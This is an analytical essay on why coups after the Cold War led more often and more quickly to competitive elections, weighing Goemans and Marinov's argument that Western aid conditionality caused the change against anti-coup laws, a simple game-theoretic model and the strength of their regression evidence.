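# Why coups after the Cold War were followed by quicker elections, and whether aid donors caused it

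## Coups, elections and Western aid before and after 1991

A coup d'état, or coup, is the seizure of executive power by soldiers or other insiders through force or the threat of it. During the Cold War, most leaders of successful coups kept power for themselves. In the decade or so after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, most held elections instead. *Coups and Democracy* (2014), the main study of this change, by the political scientists Marinov and Goemans, found that about a quarter of successful coups before 1991 led to a competitive election within five years, compared with nearly three quarters afterwards. Marinov and Goemans credit Western governments, which had begun to ask for elections in return for aid, and found that the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold them.

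Niger in 1999 is a good example of what they mean. That April the presidential guard killed the president, Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara, and the guard's commander, Major Daouda Malam Wanké, took over. According to *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), an early draft of the same study, Wanké assured the European Union that elections would come soon and asked for Western aid. He had little choice but to ask, because Niger was one of the poorest countries in the world and foreign aid paid for some 80 per cent of its operating budget. Niger held the elections later that year, and a civilian government took office.

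The case fits the theory but can't prove it, since Wanké may have meant to leave anyway. Niger's previous coup fits less well. The EU suspended aid after Baré Maïnassara seized power in 1996, but he still ruled for three years. Donors also mattered before coups happened. Niger and its neighbour Benin both began the 1990s with new democratic governments, but only Benin's survived the decade. The scholar Mamoudou Gazibo attributes this difference largely to a series of reforms in Benin that kept donors' support coming, according to a summary of his work in the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Foreign Aid and Democratization*.

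### Terms

Data sets define coups slightly differently. Goemans and Marinov count any seizure of executive authority by domestic actors who use or threaten force. This includes seizures by rebels, such as those who replaced Hissène Habré with Idriss Déby in Chad. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, require the plotters to come from inside the state, as officers or as civilian members of the government. They call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so they count the Soviet hardliners' removal of Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 as a failed coup. Goemans and Marinov report a correlation of 65 to 82 per cent between their data and other collections, so percentages from different collections will not match exactly.

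Both collections leave out self-coups, or *autogolpes*, in which leaders seize extra power while already in office. Any evidence about outside pressure in their statistics therefore applies only to newcomers. Khaled al-Azm, for example, became prime minister of Syria in 1962 through a lawful vote of confidence, then dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne dropped his case and 52 similar ones from their list. Goemans and Marinov find coups by examining how power passes from one leader to the next, so they can't detect a self-coup by a leader who stays in office.

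A competitive election, in this literature, is a national election that meets three conditions: the law allows an opposition, more than one party can run, and the leader's own office is at stake. A vote can meet all three and still be far from fair. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 went beyond these conditions by banning members of the military from standing in the elections they organised. After Niger's 2010 coup, the presidential election of early 2011 counted as competitive, but the constitutional referendum that General Salou Djibo's junta held in October 2010 would not, because nobody's office depended on it.

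A coup spell is the time from a successful coup to the next competitive election. If a second coup comes before the election, the first spell ends and a new one begins. Statisticians call the first spell "censored" because they know only that it lasted at least that long. Goemans and Marinov found 210 spells between 1960 and 2004, with an average length of eight years. The longest was Libya's, which had lasted 36 years and had not ended when their data stopped.

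Aid dependence means the Western development aid that a country receives as a share of its gross domestic product (GDP). Niger's 80 per cent is instead a share of the government's budget. Aid normally makes up a much larger share of the budget than of GDP, but the budget figure gives a better sense of what a new ruler stands to lose. Goemans and Marinov use development aid to represent everything Western governments can withhold, including military assistance, alliances and investment, because researchers can measure aid for many countries.

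Conditionality is a donor's practice of tying aid to political steps such as holding an election. The EU suspended aid after coups in Haiti (1991), Burundi (1993), Comoros (1995), Sierra Leone (1997) and Pakistan (1999), as well as after the 1996 coup in Niger. Goemans and Marinov's draft also lists the Gambia under 1997, apparently by mistake, since the coup there was in 1994.

### Why donors tolerated coups during the Cold War

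Goemans and Marinov open their draft with two coups that began alike, in Greece in 1967 and in Mali in 1991. In both countries, the army quickly removed an unpopular government after months of unrest. Mali's soldiers then gave up power in competitive elections. The Greek colonels stayed in power until 1974, when a botched foreign intervention and the prospect of war with Turkey brought them down.

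After the Greek coup, the colonels lobbied hard for American recognition, and the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, suspended its association agreement with Greece. But outside pressure of this kind was patchy. A threat to cut off aid works only if the donor is willing to carry it out and the recipient can't get the money elsewhere. The Cold War undermined both conditions. A government refused aid by one superpower could turn to the other. Both superpowers knew this, so each had a reason to keep funding a coup government that supported it, whether or not that government ever held an election.

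Western governments tended to judge a coup by which side its leaders were on. In 1962 President Kennedy supported a coup in Argentina and opposed one in Peru. That year he and his ambassador to Brazil also agreed to back military intervention there as long as it was against the left. American involvement in the removal of Salvador Allende, Chile's elected president, fits the same pattern. If donors pushed for elections in some countries and against them in others, dependence on Western aid should have had no consistent relation to whether elections followed a coup. Goemans and Marinov predict this for the years before 1991.

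### What the Soviet collapse changed

*A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014), a short summary for general readers, emphasizes the loss of Soviet aid, which more or less vanished and left coup leaders who needed foreign support with no alternative to the West. At nearly the same time, the EU, and later the United States, began to insist that new regimes schedule elections quickly or lose their aid. The 2011 draft puts more weight on this change in what Western governments wanted. With no Soviet Union to contain, they had less reason to tolerate friendly dictators.

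Coup leaders' options and donors' wishes changed at about the same time, so timing alone can't separate their effects. The distinction still matters because pressure to hold elections might fade if coup leaders again had another patron to turn to, or if Western governments again stopped caring about elections.

The argument also depends on timing. A coup is usually over within hours or days, too fast for a foreign government to stop it, and even states with troops on the spot have hesitated to intervene. Goemans and Marinov cite a count by the political scientist Victor Le Vine that found only three cases after 1990 in which French forces in Africa tried to steer a coup in progress. Donors have plenty of time to set terms in the months afterwards, when the new rulers have to pay the army and keep the economy going while rivals test their hold on power.

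Goemans and Marinov write that donors called for an elected government after a coup, whatever sort of government it had toppled. Donors did so in Niger in 1999, after the overthrow of Baré Maïnassara, who had himself come to power in a coup. Donors' written rules apply to fewer kinds of coup.

### The American clause

Anti-coup rules are laws and treaties that require a donor to suspend aid, or an organisation to suspend membership, after a coup. The American rule is a clause that Congress puts into each year's foreign-aid appropriations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2019), it began in the act for fiscal year 1985, which barred aid to El Salvador if a military coup removed its elected president. The next year's act extended the ban to every country where a military coup or decree removes a "duly elected"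 head of government, and some version has appeared in every foreign-aid appropriation since. Goemans and Marinov date the president's obligation to 1997, citing section 508 of that year's act, but that section renewed a clause more than a decade old.

The United States had a general anti-coup law for about the last five years of the Cold War, so the text of the law can't be what changed in 1991. If American pressure made a difference after that date, it must have been because the United States was more willing to use the law, or because the Soviet Union was no longer an alternative donor.

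The clause is now section 7008. The wording in force in September 2025, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), bars using money under the main aid titles to "finance directly any assistance to the government" of a country after such a coup. Congress has also widened the definition to include "a coup d'etat or decree in which the military plays a decisive role". Aid can resume once the secretary of state certifies that "a democratically elected government has taken office". Sudan has been under the restriction since its 1989 coup, which shows that a ban can last for decades without leading to an elected government.

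The ban covers only aid to the government, so it leaves out much of the aid that reaches a country through private organisations. Congress has also exempted most humanitarian aid and all aid for democracy promotion. The ban's main effect is usually to stop military assistance. Since fiscal year 2023 the secretary of state has been able to waive the ban for a particular programme on national security grounds, and first did so in 2024, for maritime security aid to Gabon.

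The executive branch also has no deadline for deciding whether a coup has happened, which gives it considerable discretion. After soldiers deposed Egypt's elected president in 2013, the State Department never issued a finding either way. When soldiers in Honduras arrested the president in 2009 and flew him out of the country, the department called it a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", reasoning that the courts and the legislature had endorsed it. The administration still suspended aid, but did so as a matter of policy, which left it free to restart some of the aid before an election.

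The clause applies only when someone deposes the head of government, so as worded it does not cover a president who seizes power while in office by cancelling elections or ruling by decree. The Congressional Research Service lists it as an open question for Congress whether the clause should cover civilian leaders who bypass term limits. At present, such leaders lose the clause's protection. When soldiers removed Niger's president Mamadou Tandja in 2010, after he had overstayed his constitutional term, the State Department reasoned that he was no longer "duly elected" and that the ban therefore did not apply to the soldiers.

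### The European, American and African rules

The EU's commitment dates from 28 November 1991, when the Council and the member states adopted a resolution on human rights, democracy and development (European Commission, *Report on the implementation of the Resolution of the Council*, 1992). In March of that year, the Commission had already announced a general approach linking development aid to respect for human rights and support for democracy, in its memo *Human Rights, Democracy and Development* (1991). Goemans and Marinov treat the resolution as comparable to the American clause, but it covers much more than coups and could in principle apply to a sitting president who abolishes elections. It also leaves more to the judgement of the governments that apply it.

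In the same year, on 5 June 1991, the General Assembly of the Organization of American States approved Resolution 1080, which the *Journal of Democracy* reprinted in *Documents on Democracy*. The resolution provides for a meeting of foreign ministers after an irregular interruption of the democratic process in any member state. As worded, it applies no matter who causes the interruption, but it doesn't automatically cut aid.

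African rules against unconstitutional changes of government came too late to explain why coup leaders began to hold elections in the early 1990s. The Organisation of African Unity, predecessor of the African Union (AU), issued declarations against such changes in 1999 and 2000. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the regional bloc to which Niger then belonged, followed in 2001 with a protocol that rejects power obtained or kept by unconstitutional means and provides for suspension from the bloc's decision-making bodies. *The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance: Past, Present and Future*, a journal article on the AU's later treaty, describes how the AU Commission persuaded member governments to authorise a binding text, partly by pointing out how many declarations they had already adopted. The AU adopted the Charter on 30 January 2007, and it came into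 force on 15 February 2012.

The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* has the most detailed list of forbidden takeovers. Article 23 covers coups against democratically elected governments and the replacement of such governments by mercenaries or rebels. It also covers an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election, and any change to the constitution that amounts to "an infringement on the principles of democratic change of government". This is the clearest provision in any of these rules against a leader who seizes power from within, although somebody still has to decide which amendments infringe the principle. The list does not mention coups against dictators, but the words "inter alia" leave it open-ended.

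Article 25 sets out the penalties. If diplomacy fails, the AU's Peace and Security Council must immediately suspend the country from the Union's activities. The Union may also impose economic sanctions and may try the perpetrators in its own court. The fourth paragraph bars the perpetrators from taking part in the elections that bring democracy back, and from responsible political office.

The American clause does not include that last bar. Under it, aid can resume once an elected government takes office, whoever leads that government. A coup leader can therefore satisfy the clause by winning the election himself. Gabon's coup leader did so in 2025, and the United States lifted its restriction.

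## When a coup leader gains more from an election than from holding on

A coup leader who calls a real election may lose the power he has just risked his life to take. Goemans and Marinov use a small mathematical model to work out when he would call one anyway. The model appears in their 2011 draft and in an appendix to *Coups and Democracy*. In it, a plotter decides whether to attempt a coup and, if it succeeds, whether to call an election or try to rule without one.

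### The plotter's two decisions

The model scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Ruling without elections scores 1 and failure scores 0. A plotter who leaves the government alone gets t_sq, which is what the status quo is worth to him, in policies he likes or in money that comes his way. If he attempts a coup, it succeeds with probability a. (Goemans and Marinov write α for this probability and β for the one called b below.)

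After a successful coup, the coup leader can call an election, which is worth t_m to him. The m stands for the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of political opinion, and the model assumes that an elected government does what this voter wants. The leader can instead try to stay in power without an election, and he succeeds with probability b. If he fails, someone else takes over and he gets 0.

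Solving the model starts with the second decision. Trying to stay yields 1 with probability b and 0 otherwise, so on average it is worth b. The leader therefore tries to stay if b is at least t_m and calls an election if b is lower. A successful coup is worth V, the larger of b and t_m. Before the coup, an attempt is worth a × V, so the plotter goes ahead if that is at least t_sq.

In the model, a plotter can leave power after the election and still gain from the coup, as long as he likes what the voters choose much better than what he had before. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, read the argument as implying that only people who expect to win elections will stage coups, but the model does not require that expectation.

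Officers in real juntas often disagree about whether to hold on to power. After Turkey's 1960 coup, General Gürsel wanted a quick return to civilian government, while some younger officers wanted to stay and reform the country. Gürsel's side won. In Peru two years later, the senior general, Ricardo Pérez Godoy, wanted to negotiate with the elected Congress, but his younger colleagues overruled him. The model doesn't represent factions separately. Their strength is included in the probabilities, so a higher b can mean that the officers who want to stay are stronger.

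### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a coup has an even chance of success (a = 0.5) and an election would be worth 0.4 to the plotter (t_m = 0.4).

| Situation | b | t_sq | V | a × V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses for elections | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.35 | Coup, no election |
| Donors press for elections | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.20 | No coup |
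| Another patron supports the coup leader | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.30 | Coup, no election |
| Donors press, and the plotter does worse under the present government | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.20 | Coup, then an election |

With no outside pressure, a successful plotter would rather stay in power (0.7) than call an election (0.4), and attempting a coup is worth more to him than the status quo. When donors threaten to withhold aid, the value of staying, b, falls to 0.3, and he would rather call an election. But a half chance of 0.4 is worth only 0.20, less than the 0.25 he gets from the status quo, so he doesn't attempt a coup. If an alternative patron raises b back to 0.6, he attempts a coup but doesn't call an election if it succeeds. The last row keeps the donors' pressure but makes the government worse for the plotter, so that the status quo is worth less than 0.20 to him and he attempts a coup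 in order to hold an election.

This plotter loses interest in a coup once b drops below 0.5, before it reaches the 0.4 at which an election would become attractive. Donors who lower b to get an election would instead deter his coup. Lowering b below 0.4 has no further effect, because V stays at 0.4 and the attempt is still worth 0.20. The plotter with a status quo of 0.15 will therefore go ahead however far b falls.

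### Why donors affect the second decision

Most conditions that make coups easy also make it easy to stay in power. Goemans and Marinov give the example of a weak state, where a few officers can take the capital and civil society is too undeveloped to force an election on them. State weakness therefore raises both a and b. As a result, coups are most common where elections are least likely to follow, which may be why scholars had mostly ignored post-coup elections. Artificial intelligence might also raise both a and b if it replaced some of the people whose cooperation a coup leader needs.

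Some conditions affect only a. For example, armies with long experience of coups get better at them. In Spain in 1981, the plotters forgot to cut the king's telephone line, and he used it to call loyal officers. A more experienced army might have cut it, but we could infer little from that about whether it wanted to govern.

Goemans and Marinov argue that Western pressure after the Cold War is unusual because it lowers b and has little or no effect on a. The poorest countries are the most exposed to coups, and their new rulers also need aid the most.

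### The deterrence prediction

In the example, donors prevented the coup by setting terms for what would happen after it. If plotters expect to have to call an election, power is worth less to them and fewer will risk a coup. One of the three hypotheses in *Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov 2008), an earlier draft of the study, was that the number of coups fell after the Cold War.

Coups did become rarer. The 210 coup spells in the 2011 draft average about 5.4 a year from 1960 to 1990 and 3.1 a year from 1991 to 2004, even though the break-up of the Soviet Union had added new, unstable countries to the count. Every year in the data before 1991 had at least one successful coup, while some later years had none. Economic growth is an unlikely explanation, since average income outside the West was slightly lower in 1995 than in 1975.

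The 2008 draft also reports that coup-installed leaders governed 42 countries in 1976 and only 21 in 2004. This is weaker evidence of deterrence, because quicker elections remove coup leaders sooner, so the number would fall even if donors deterred nobody.

Part of the decline came in the 1980s, before the Soviet collapse, which is a problem for the theory. Goemans and Marinov reply that American policy was already shifting then, especially in Latin America. They call the decline only "broadly consistent" with their argument and did not attempt a proper test. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo likewise finds that coups against democracies began to succeed less often during the Cold War.

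In Africa, by contrast, coups declined only after donors had changed their terms. According to *Understanding the Resurgence of Coups in West Africa*, the continent still had many coups and coup attempts in the 1990s. They fell dramatically between 2000 and 2018 and have increased again since 2019. If donors' terms deterred African plotters, the plotters took most of a decade to believe the threat. African organisations adopted their own rules against coups at about the time coups fell, so those rules may explain part of the decline.

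### Guardian coups

A plotter who plans to hold an election will attempt a coup only if a × t_m is at least t_sq. Since a is less than 1, he must prefer the government voters would choose to the present one by enough to make up for the risk of failure. Goemans and Marinov call this a "guardian coup", in which soldiers remove a corrupt or inept government and promise to hold elections after cleaning up the system. Their examples are Turkey in 1960, Portugal in 1974 and Bangladesh in January 2007.

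Plotters have no such reason to overthrow a newly elected government. Its policies are already close to what voters want, so another election would produce much the same policies, and t_sq equals t_m. Anyone who overthrows it must intend to stay in power. Goemans and Marinov cite Franco's revolt after the Spanish left won the 1936 election and Pinochet's coup against Allende as examples. Where plotters do better under the current government than they would under an elected one, coups should be rare, and any that happen should replace one unelected ruler with another.

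Whether plotters gain from an election depends on how they feel about the voters' likely choice, not just on the government's unpopularity. The Greek government of 1967 was unpopular too, but the colonels seized power just before an election that the left expected to win, and they would have liked a left-wing government even less.

Pressure on b deters plotters who want to stay in power but not guardians, so guardian coups should make up a larger share of coups after 1991. The 2008 draft tests this indirectly. Unlike later plotters, leaders who seized power before 1991 could not have known that donors would soon demand elections. Among countries still waiting for an election after 1991, those whose coup dated from the Cold War had about a third of the odds of holding one in a given year, compared with those whose coup came later. That fits the prediction, but the estimate is no longer statistically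 significant once the analysis accounts for years since the coup. The older leaders may simply have had longer to entrench themselves.

Bermeo calls a coup "promissory" if its leaders claim to be defending democracy and promise elections as soon as possible. In her data, the promissory share of successful coups against democracies rose from 35 per cent before 1990 to 85 per cent afterwards. The second figure is based on only 13 coups from 1991 to 2014, 11 of them promissory, listed in *Supplemental Material for Nancy Bermeo, "On Democratic Backsliding"* (2016). Leaders who intend to stay in power also have reason to promise elections if that keeps aid coming for another year, so the figures don't measure how many of these leaders were guardians.

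Protests give a better idea of whether a government was unpopular. Yukawa, Hidaka and colleagues (2022), in *Coup d'état and a democratic signal*, argue that nonviolent protests have encouraged coup attempts since the Cold War, as the model predicts. But Dahl and Gleditsch find that only 13 per cent of coups fall in the same calendar year as a popular mobilisation, and about 40 per cent within a four-year window. They also point out that the Portuguese officers of 1974 wanted to end the colonial wars and reform relations between the army and the government, and did not set out to create a democracy. Many people feared a Marxist dictatorship, but mass demonstrations after the coup helped the moderates win. On this account, the crowds changed what the officers could get away with, and so lowered b in the model without any help from donors.

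### Do donors work only through b?

The assumption that a does not depend on donors matters most for guardian coups. If Western hostility also made coups harder to carry out, and a fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the attempt in the last row of the table would be worth 0.12, less than the status quo of 0.15, so donors would deter the guardian as well. The 2008 draft allowed for an effect on a, but neither draft measures one.

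Donors might also change t_m, although the 2008 draft assumes they don't. Suppose they reward an elected government with new aid, and some of the benefit reaches the plotter or his supporters. If this raises t_m from 0.4 to 0.55, the coup in the second row, which pressure had prevented, becomes worth 0.275, and the plotter attempts it. Rewarding coup leaders who leave can therefore encourage coups, even though threatening to punish those who stay can discourage them.

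The pressure may depend on whom the coup removes. Johnson and Thyne, in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, argue that protests make foreign governments less likely to punish coup leaders. Guinea-Bissau in 2003 looks like an example. President Yala had little support among the country's donors, and when the officers who overthrew him promised elections, Western governments praised and supported them. If donors are generally this lenient, b stays higher after a coup against an unpopular government, and some would-be guardians might then be able to stay in power.

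The evidence on coups against elected governments conflicts. The model suggests that leaders of these coups should want to stay in power unless someone penalizes them for staying. *How to sell a coup*, a study of military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014, argues that leaders who oust elected governments are indeed less likely to hold elections, except when they are tied to American military aid. The 2008 draft, however, found no clear difference between coups against electoral democracies and other coups in how soon elections followed.

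Staying in power is also dangerous for coup leaders who face no foreign pressure. Dahl and Gleditsch report that over a third of leaders who lose power irregularly are in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2 per cent of those who leave by regular means. Fewer than half of coup leaders last two years in office. An election can be a safer way out, so coup leaders have a reason to call one even where donors have no influence.

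### If the coup leader can run and win

In the model, an election ends the coup leader's rule, since he can't stand in it or rig it. Both assumptions make the donors' policy look better than it is, and a small addition to the example shows by how much.

Let w be the leader's chance of winning, and suppose that winning is worth as much to him as ruling without a vote. Calling an election is then worth w + (1 − w) × t_m. In the second row of the table, where pressure had stopped the coup, an even chance of winning raises the value of an election from 0.4 to 0.7. The coup attempt is then worth 0.35, the same as when nobody pressed for elections. Even a one-in-six chance of winning makes the attempt worth 0.25, which is enough to make him try. In both cases, donor pressure still leads to an election but no longer deters the coup.

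Bermeo finds that coup leaders or their preferred candidates won half of the post-coup elections that Western observers rated acceptable. Asiedu's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* describes how courts in both countries certified votes that turned military rulers into constitutional presidents.

Rigging also raises w, and an election can be competitive without being fair. A donor who restores aid after any multiparty vote therefore does less to discourage the next coup than one who insists on a vote the leader could lose.

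The African Union tries to bring w down to 0 by banning coup leaders from standing in these elections. The ban works only if the leader gains nothing from an ally's victory. After Madagascar's 2009 coup, both the coup leader and the president he had ousted were barred from the 2013 election. Each backed a stand-in, and the coup leader's candidate won with 54 per cent of the vote.

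## The statistical evidence that aid-dependent countries voted sooner

If donors make it harder for a coup leader to rule without a vote, elections should come soonest in the countries that need aid most, and only after donors begin to demand them. *Coups and Democracy* tests both predictions on coups before and after 1991. The rise in elections after coups is too large to be chance. The evidence that aid dependence caused the rise is weaker. It comes from only a few dozen elections, and the effect is probably smaller than the published figures suggest.

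### Counting coups and elections

The data on coups come from Archigos, a database Goemans helped build that records who led each country and how each leader gained and lost office. Marinov and Goemans left out cases where foreign forces acted alone, and assassinations by people with no means of taking power. The data on elections come from NELDA, a data set of national elections that Marinov compiled with the political scientist Susan Hyde.

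The published study has 249 coups. The 2011 draft has 233, from 1960 to 2004, which yield only 210 coup spells, partly because Goemans and Marinov keep only the last coup in any calendar year. A junta that loses power to another junta within months can therefore drop out of the data instead of being counted as holding no election. This makes elections look slightly more common after coups in both periods. Counting rebel takeovers as coups seems to matter little, since Goemans and Marinov report in their 2008 draft that leaving them out does not change their main claims.

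### The change in the raw figures

From 1945 to 1990, 59 of 218 coups led to a competitive election within five years, or 27 per cent. From 1991 to 2006, 31 of 43 did, or 72 per cent. These totals add up to 261, so they can't cover exactly the same events as the 249 coups in the data set. With only 43 later coups, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 59 and 85 per cent, but even 59 per cent is about twice the earlier rate.

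The size of the change varies little between versions of the study. The two rates are 20 and 68 per cent in the 2008 draft, and 25 and 74 per cent in the 2011 draft. According to a March 2012 summary of *Coups and Democracy*, which was then unpublished, two thirds of countries with a coup after 1991 held elections within five years.

To examine the role of aid, the published study divides countries at a threshold of aid worth 6 per cent of GDP. The figures below show the shares of countries that held an election.

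| Aid dependence | Before 1991 | After 1991 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 per cent of GDP | 0.29 | 0.48 | +0.19 |
| Above 6 per cent of GDP | 0.18 | 0.64 | +0.46 |

Elections became more common in both more and less aid-dependent countries, but the rise was 27 percentage points larger in the more dependent group, as the theory predicts. However, 11 of those points come from the Cold War, when aid-dependent countries were less likely than others to hold elections. After 1991 they were 16 points more likely, a gap that could easily arise by chance if the two post-1991 groups were about equal in size.

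The 19-point rise in the low-aid group also needs explaining, because donors had less aid to withhold there. Western governments may have used trade, loans or military ties instead, or something unrelated to donors may have made elections more common everywhere.

### Why the two groups don't match the 43 coups

The later shares in the table are 48 and 64 per cent, yet 72 per cent of coups after 1991 led to elections. The average of two groups can't be higher than both of them, so the groups, which together contain 74 observations, must include something besides the 43 new coups.

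The 2008 draft probably explains the difference. Of its 202 coup spells, 31 began before 1991 and were still running when the Cold War ended, and Goemans and Marinov counted these in both periods. Adding 31 to 43 gives 74. If these are the extra observations, the later groups mix new coup leaders with dictators who had taken power years or decades earlier, and only about 5 to 16 of the 31 older spells ended in an election.

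Including the older spells is reasonable in principle, since donors could press an old dictator as well as a new one, but it brings in governments that differed from those of Niger or Mali in much more than aid. Syria and Libya had two of the longest spells in the data, and the 2011 draft's rough sketch of the cases places both, along with Iraq and Myanmar, among the countries with little aid after 1991. These governments had already survived for years when donors changed their terms. A cleaner comparison would divide only the 43 new coups by aid dependence.

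### The yearly regression

A five-year cutoff treats an election after four months the same as one after four years. It also handles spells badly when a second coup cuts them short. So for its main test, *Coups and Democracy* records whether the country held a competitive election in each year of each spell. A country that waits three years contributes two years without an election and one with. If another coup interrupts the wait, the years before it still count.

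The statistical method is a probit regression. It gives each country-year a score by adding up several factors, each multiplied by a coefficient that the regression estimates. It then uses the normal curve to convert the score into the probability of an election. A score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance, −1 means 16 per cent, and −2 means about 2 per cent.

For the years after 1991, the coefficient on aid is 1.014, with a standard error of 0.475. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance. Researchers usually want an estimate to be at least about twice its standard error, and this one is just above that. The coefficient could plausibly be as low as 0.08, which would be almost no effect, or as high as 1.95. For the years before 1991, the coefficient can't be distinguished from zero.

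The two drafts used a logit regression, which is similar to a probit but usually gives coefficients about 1.6 to 1.8 times as large for the same effect. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Method | Aid coefficient before 1991 | Aid coefficient after 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 draft | Logit | 0.27 (1.82) | 3.27 (1.26) |
| 2011 draft | Logit | −0.25 (1.70) | 2.71 (0.84) |
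| Published study | Probit | Not distinguishable from zero | 1.01 (0.48) |

The estimated effect after 1991 is positive in all three versions, which is reassuring. But on a common scale, the published estimate is the smallest, a little over half the size of the first, and the least precise relative to its size.

In the 2011 draft, Goemans and Marinov also controlled for years since the coup, income per person, economic growth, French colonial history, whether soldiers carried out the coup and whether the country had been an electoral democracy. Their later sample has 301 country-years from 46 countries. Years from the same spell resemble one another, so they adjusted the standard errors to avoid treating each year as independent evidence.

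The number of elections matters more than the number of years. The two samples together contain about 96 elections, and the draft counts 55 post-coup elections during the Cold War. That leaves roughly 40 afterwards to estimate the effects of seven factors at once, so a few unusual countries could change the result substantially.

Dictatorships that carried over from the Cold War don't seem to account for the whole result. The 2008 draft includes a separate control for spells that began before 1991, and aid still has a clear positive effect. However, a simple control can't remove every difference between Syria and Mali.

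### How much difference aid made

The published study reports a yearly chance of an election of 0.13 for a country at the 25th percentile of aid dependence (more dependent than a quarter of observations) and 0.30 for one at the 75th (more dependent than three quarters). If those chances stayed the same every year, the first country would have about a 50 per cent chance of holding an election within five years (1 − 0.87⁵), and the second about 83 per cent (1 − 0.70⁵).

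The percentiles behind this apparently large effect don't fit the coefficient. Raising the probability from 0.13 to 0.30 requires an increase of 0.60 in the probit score. With a coefficient of 1.014, aid would have to rise by about 59 per cent of GDP. Average aid dependence in the sample is only 9.3 per cent of GDP, and if a quarter of the observations were at 59 per cent or more, they alone would push the average to nearly 15 per cent. Aid may have been higher after 1991, but hardly by enough to make such levels common.

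In the 2011 draft, Goemans and Marinov report almost the same pair of numbers, 0.12 and 0.30, but for a move from two standard deviations below average aid to two above, a difference of about 51 per cent of GDP. Based on the sample's overall figures, the lower end would be negative aid, which no country in the data received. The published study may have kept a similar calculation and described it as a comparison of percentiles.

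More typical differences in aid give smaller effects. The next table shows these effects, calculated by starting from the published yearly chance of 13 per cent and applying the published coefficient.

| Additional aid, as a share of GDP | Yearly chance of an election | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 50% |
| 10 points | 15% | 56% |
| 20 points | 18% | 62% |
| 59 points | 30% | 83% |

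A large increase in aid, equal to 20 percentage points of GDP, raises the chance of an election within five years by 12 points, close to the 16-point gap between the high-aid and low-aid groups in the raw figures. An effect of this size still matters, but it can't account for most of a rise from 27 to 72 per cent.

The five-year figures are approximate because the chance of an election isn't constant. In the 2011 draft, the odds after 1991 fall by about 6 per cent with each year since the coup. The draft calculates the yearly chances with every factor except aid set at its average, including time since the coup, which averages seven and a half years in the data. A leader in his first year would therefore have a better chance of holding an election than the table implies.

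### Did donors actually cut aid?

The theory requires donors to carry out their threats at least sometimes. Goemans and Marinov checked this by comparing Western aid in the year of each coup with aid in the year before. Aid fell by 20 per cent on average for coups after 1991, but didn't change for earlier ones. The comparison covers 150 coups in the earlier period and 35 in the later one, and the difference between the periods is statistically significant. Countries that went on to hold elections were also much more likely to have their aid restored to its earlier level.

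This is some of the best evidence in the study because it concerns what donors did, rather than using a percentage of GDP as a proxy for pressure. Disruption to aid projects alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since coups presumably disrupted projects during the Cold War too, when aid held steady. However, the test doesn't compare these countries with ones that had no coup, so a general decline in aid during the 1990s could explain part of the drop.

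The same finding is a problem for the main regression. The 2011 draft measures aid in the year before each observation, which for most years of a spell is aid received after the coup. Suppose a junta announces an election for next year and donors restore its aid. The regression will show high aid followed by an election, even if the officers had planned to leave anyway. A junta that refuses to hold an election loses aid, and so looks less dependent than it was. Both errors make aid seem more effective than it is.

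The bias may be modest, because a 20 per cent cut would lower a country's aid from, say, 10 per cent of GDP to 8, which is a small change compared with the differences between countries. Using each country's aid level from before the coup would largely avoid the problem.

### How firm is the contrast with the Cold War?

The argument holds only if aid mattered more after 1991 than before. The right test is on the difference between the aid coefficients for the two periods, since one can be significant and the other not by chance. In the published study, the p-value of that difference is 0.0535. If the effect of aid had not changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about once in 19 tries, slightly more often than the once in 20 that researchers usually accept.

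Narrowly missing that threshold is no reason to dismiss the result, but the drafts give it weaker support. If we treat their two periods as independent samples, the p-value would be about 0.12 with the 2011 figures and 0.17 with the 2008 figures.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the Cold War estimate. In the 2011 draft, the plausible range for that coefficient is about −3.6 to 3.1, which includes the post-1991 estimate of 2.7. The Cold War data are therefore consistent with aid having had no effect, as the theory predicts, but they can't rule out an effect as large as the one estimated after 1991.

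Goemans and Marinov also defend the comparison against the objection that many other things changed around 1991, perhaps including the public's patience with military rule. They point out that such a change would distort the aid estimate only if it were also related to aid dependence, and they see no particular reason to expect that. This argument works for changes that affected all countries equally, but less well for changes concentrated in poor countries, or in Africa, where many of the aid-dependent coup states were.

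### Pressure that aid doesn't measure

The regression uses the amount of aid a country receives as a proxy for donor pressure, whether or not any donor threatened to withdraw the aid. Two countries with the same aid can face different demands, and Goemans and Marinov acknowledge that donors didn't apply their conditions consistently. They claim only that the West as a whole became more willing to tie aid to elections.

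In the 2011 draft, former French colonies' odds of holding an election in a given year after 1991 were about two and a half times those of other countries with similar aid, income and growth. Before 1991 they had no such advantage. Goemans and Marinov suggest that France set strict economic terms which the aid figures don't capture, or that coup leaders feared French troops. Either explanation would support the idea that outside pressure led to quicker elections, but would weaken the case for using aid to measure that pressure. Chacha and Powell (2016), in *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization*, also look beyond aid to a country's wider economic ties.

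After 1991, elections were more likely when economic growth was faster. This is harder to fit into the theory, because good times should help a ruler stay in office without an election. Goemans and Marinov call the finding puzzling. Perhaps leaders who had promised elections regained aid and investment, and growth followed. If so, growth and aid would both partly reflect a leader's earlier decision to hold an election.

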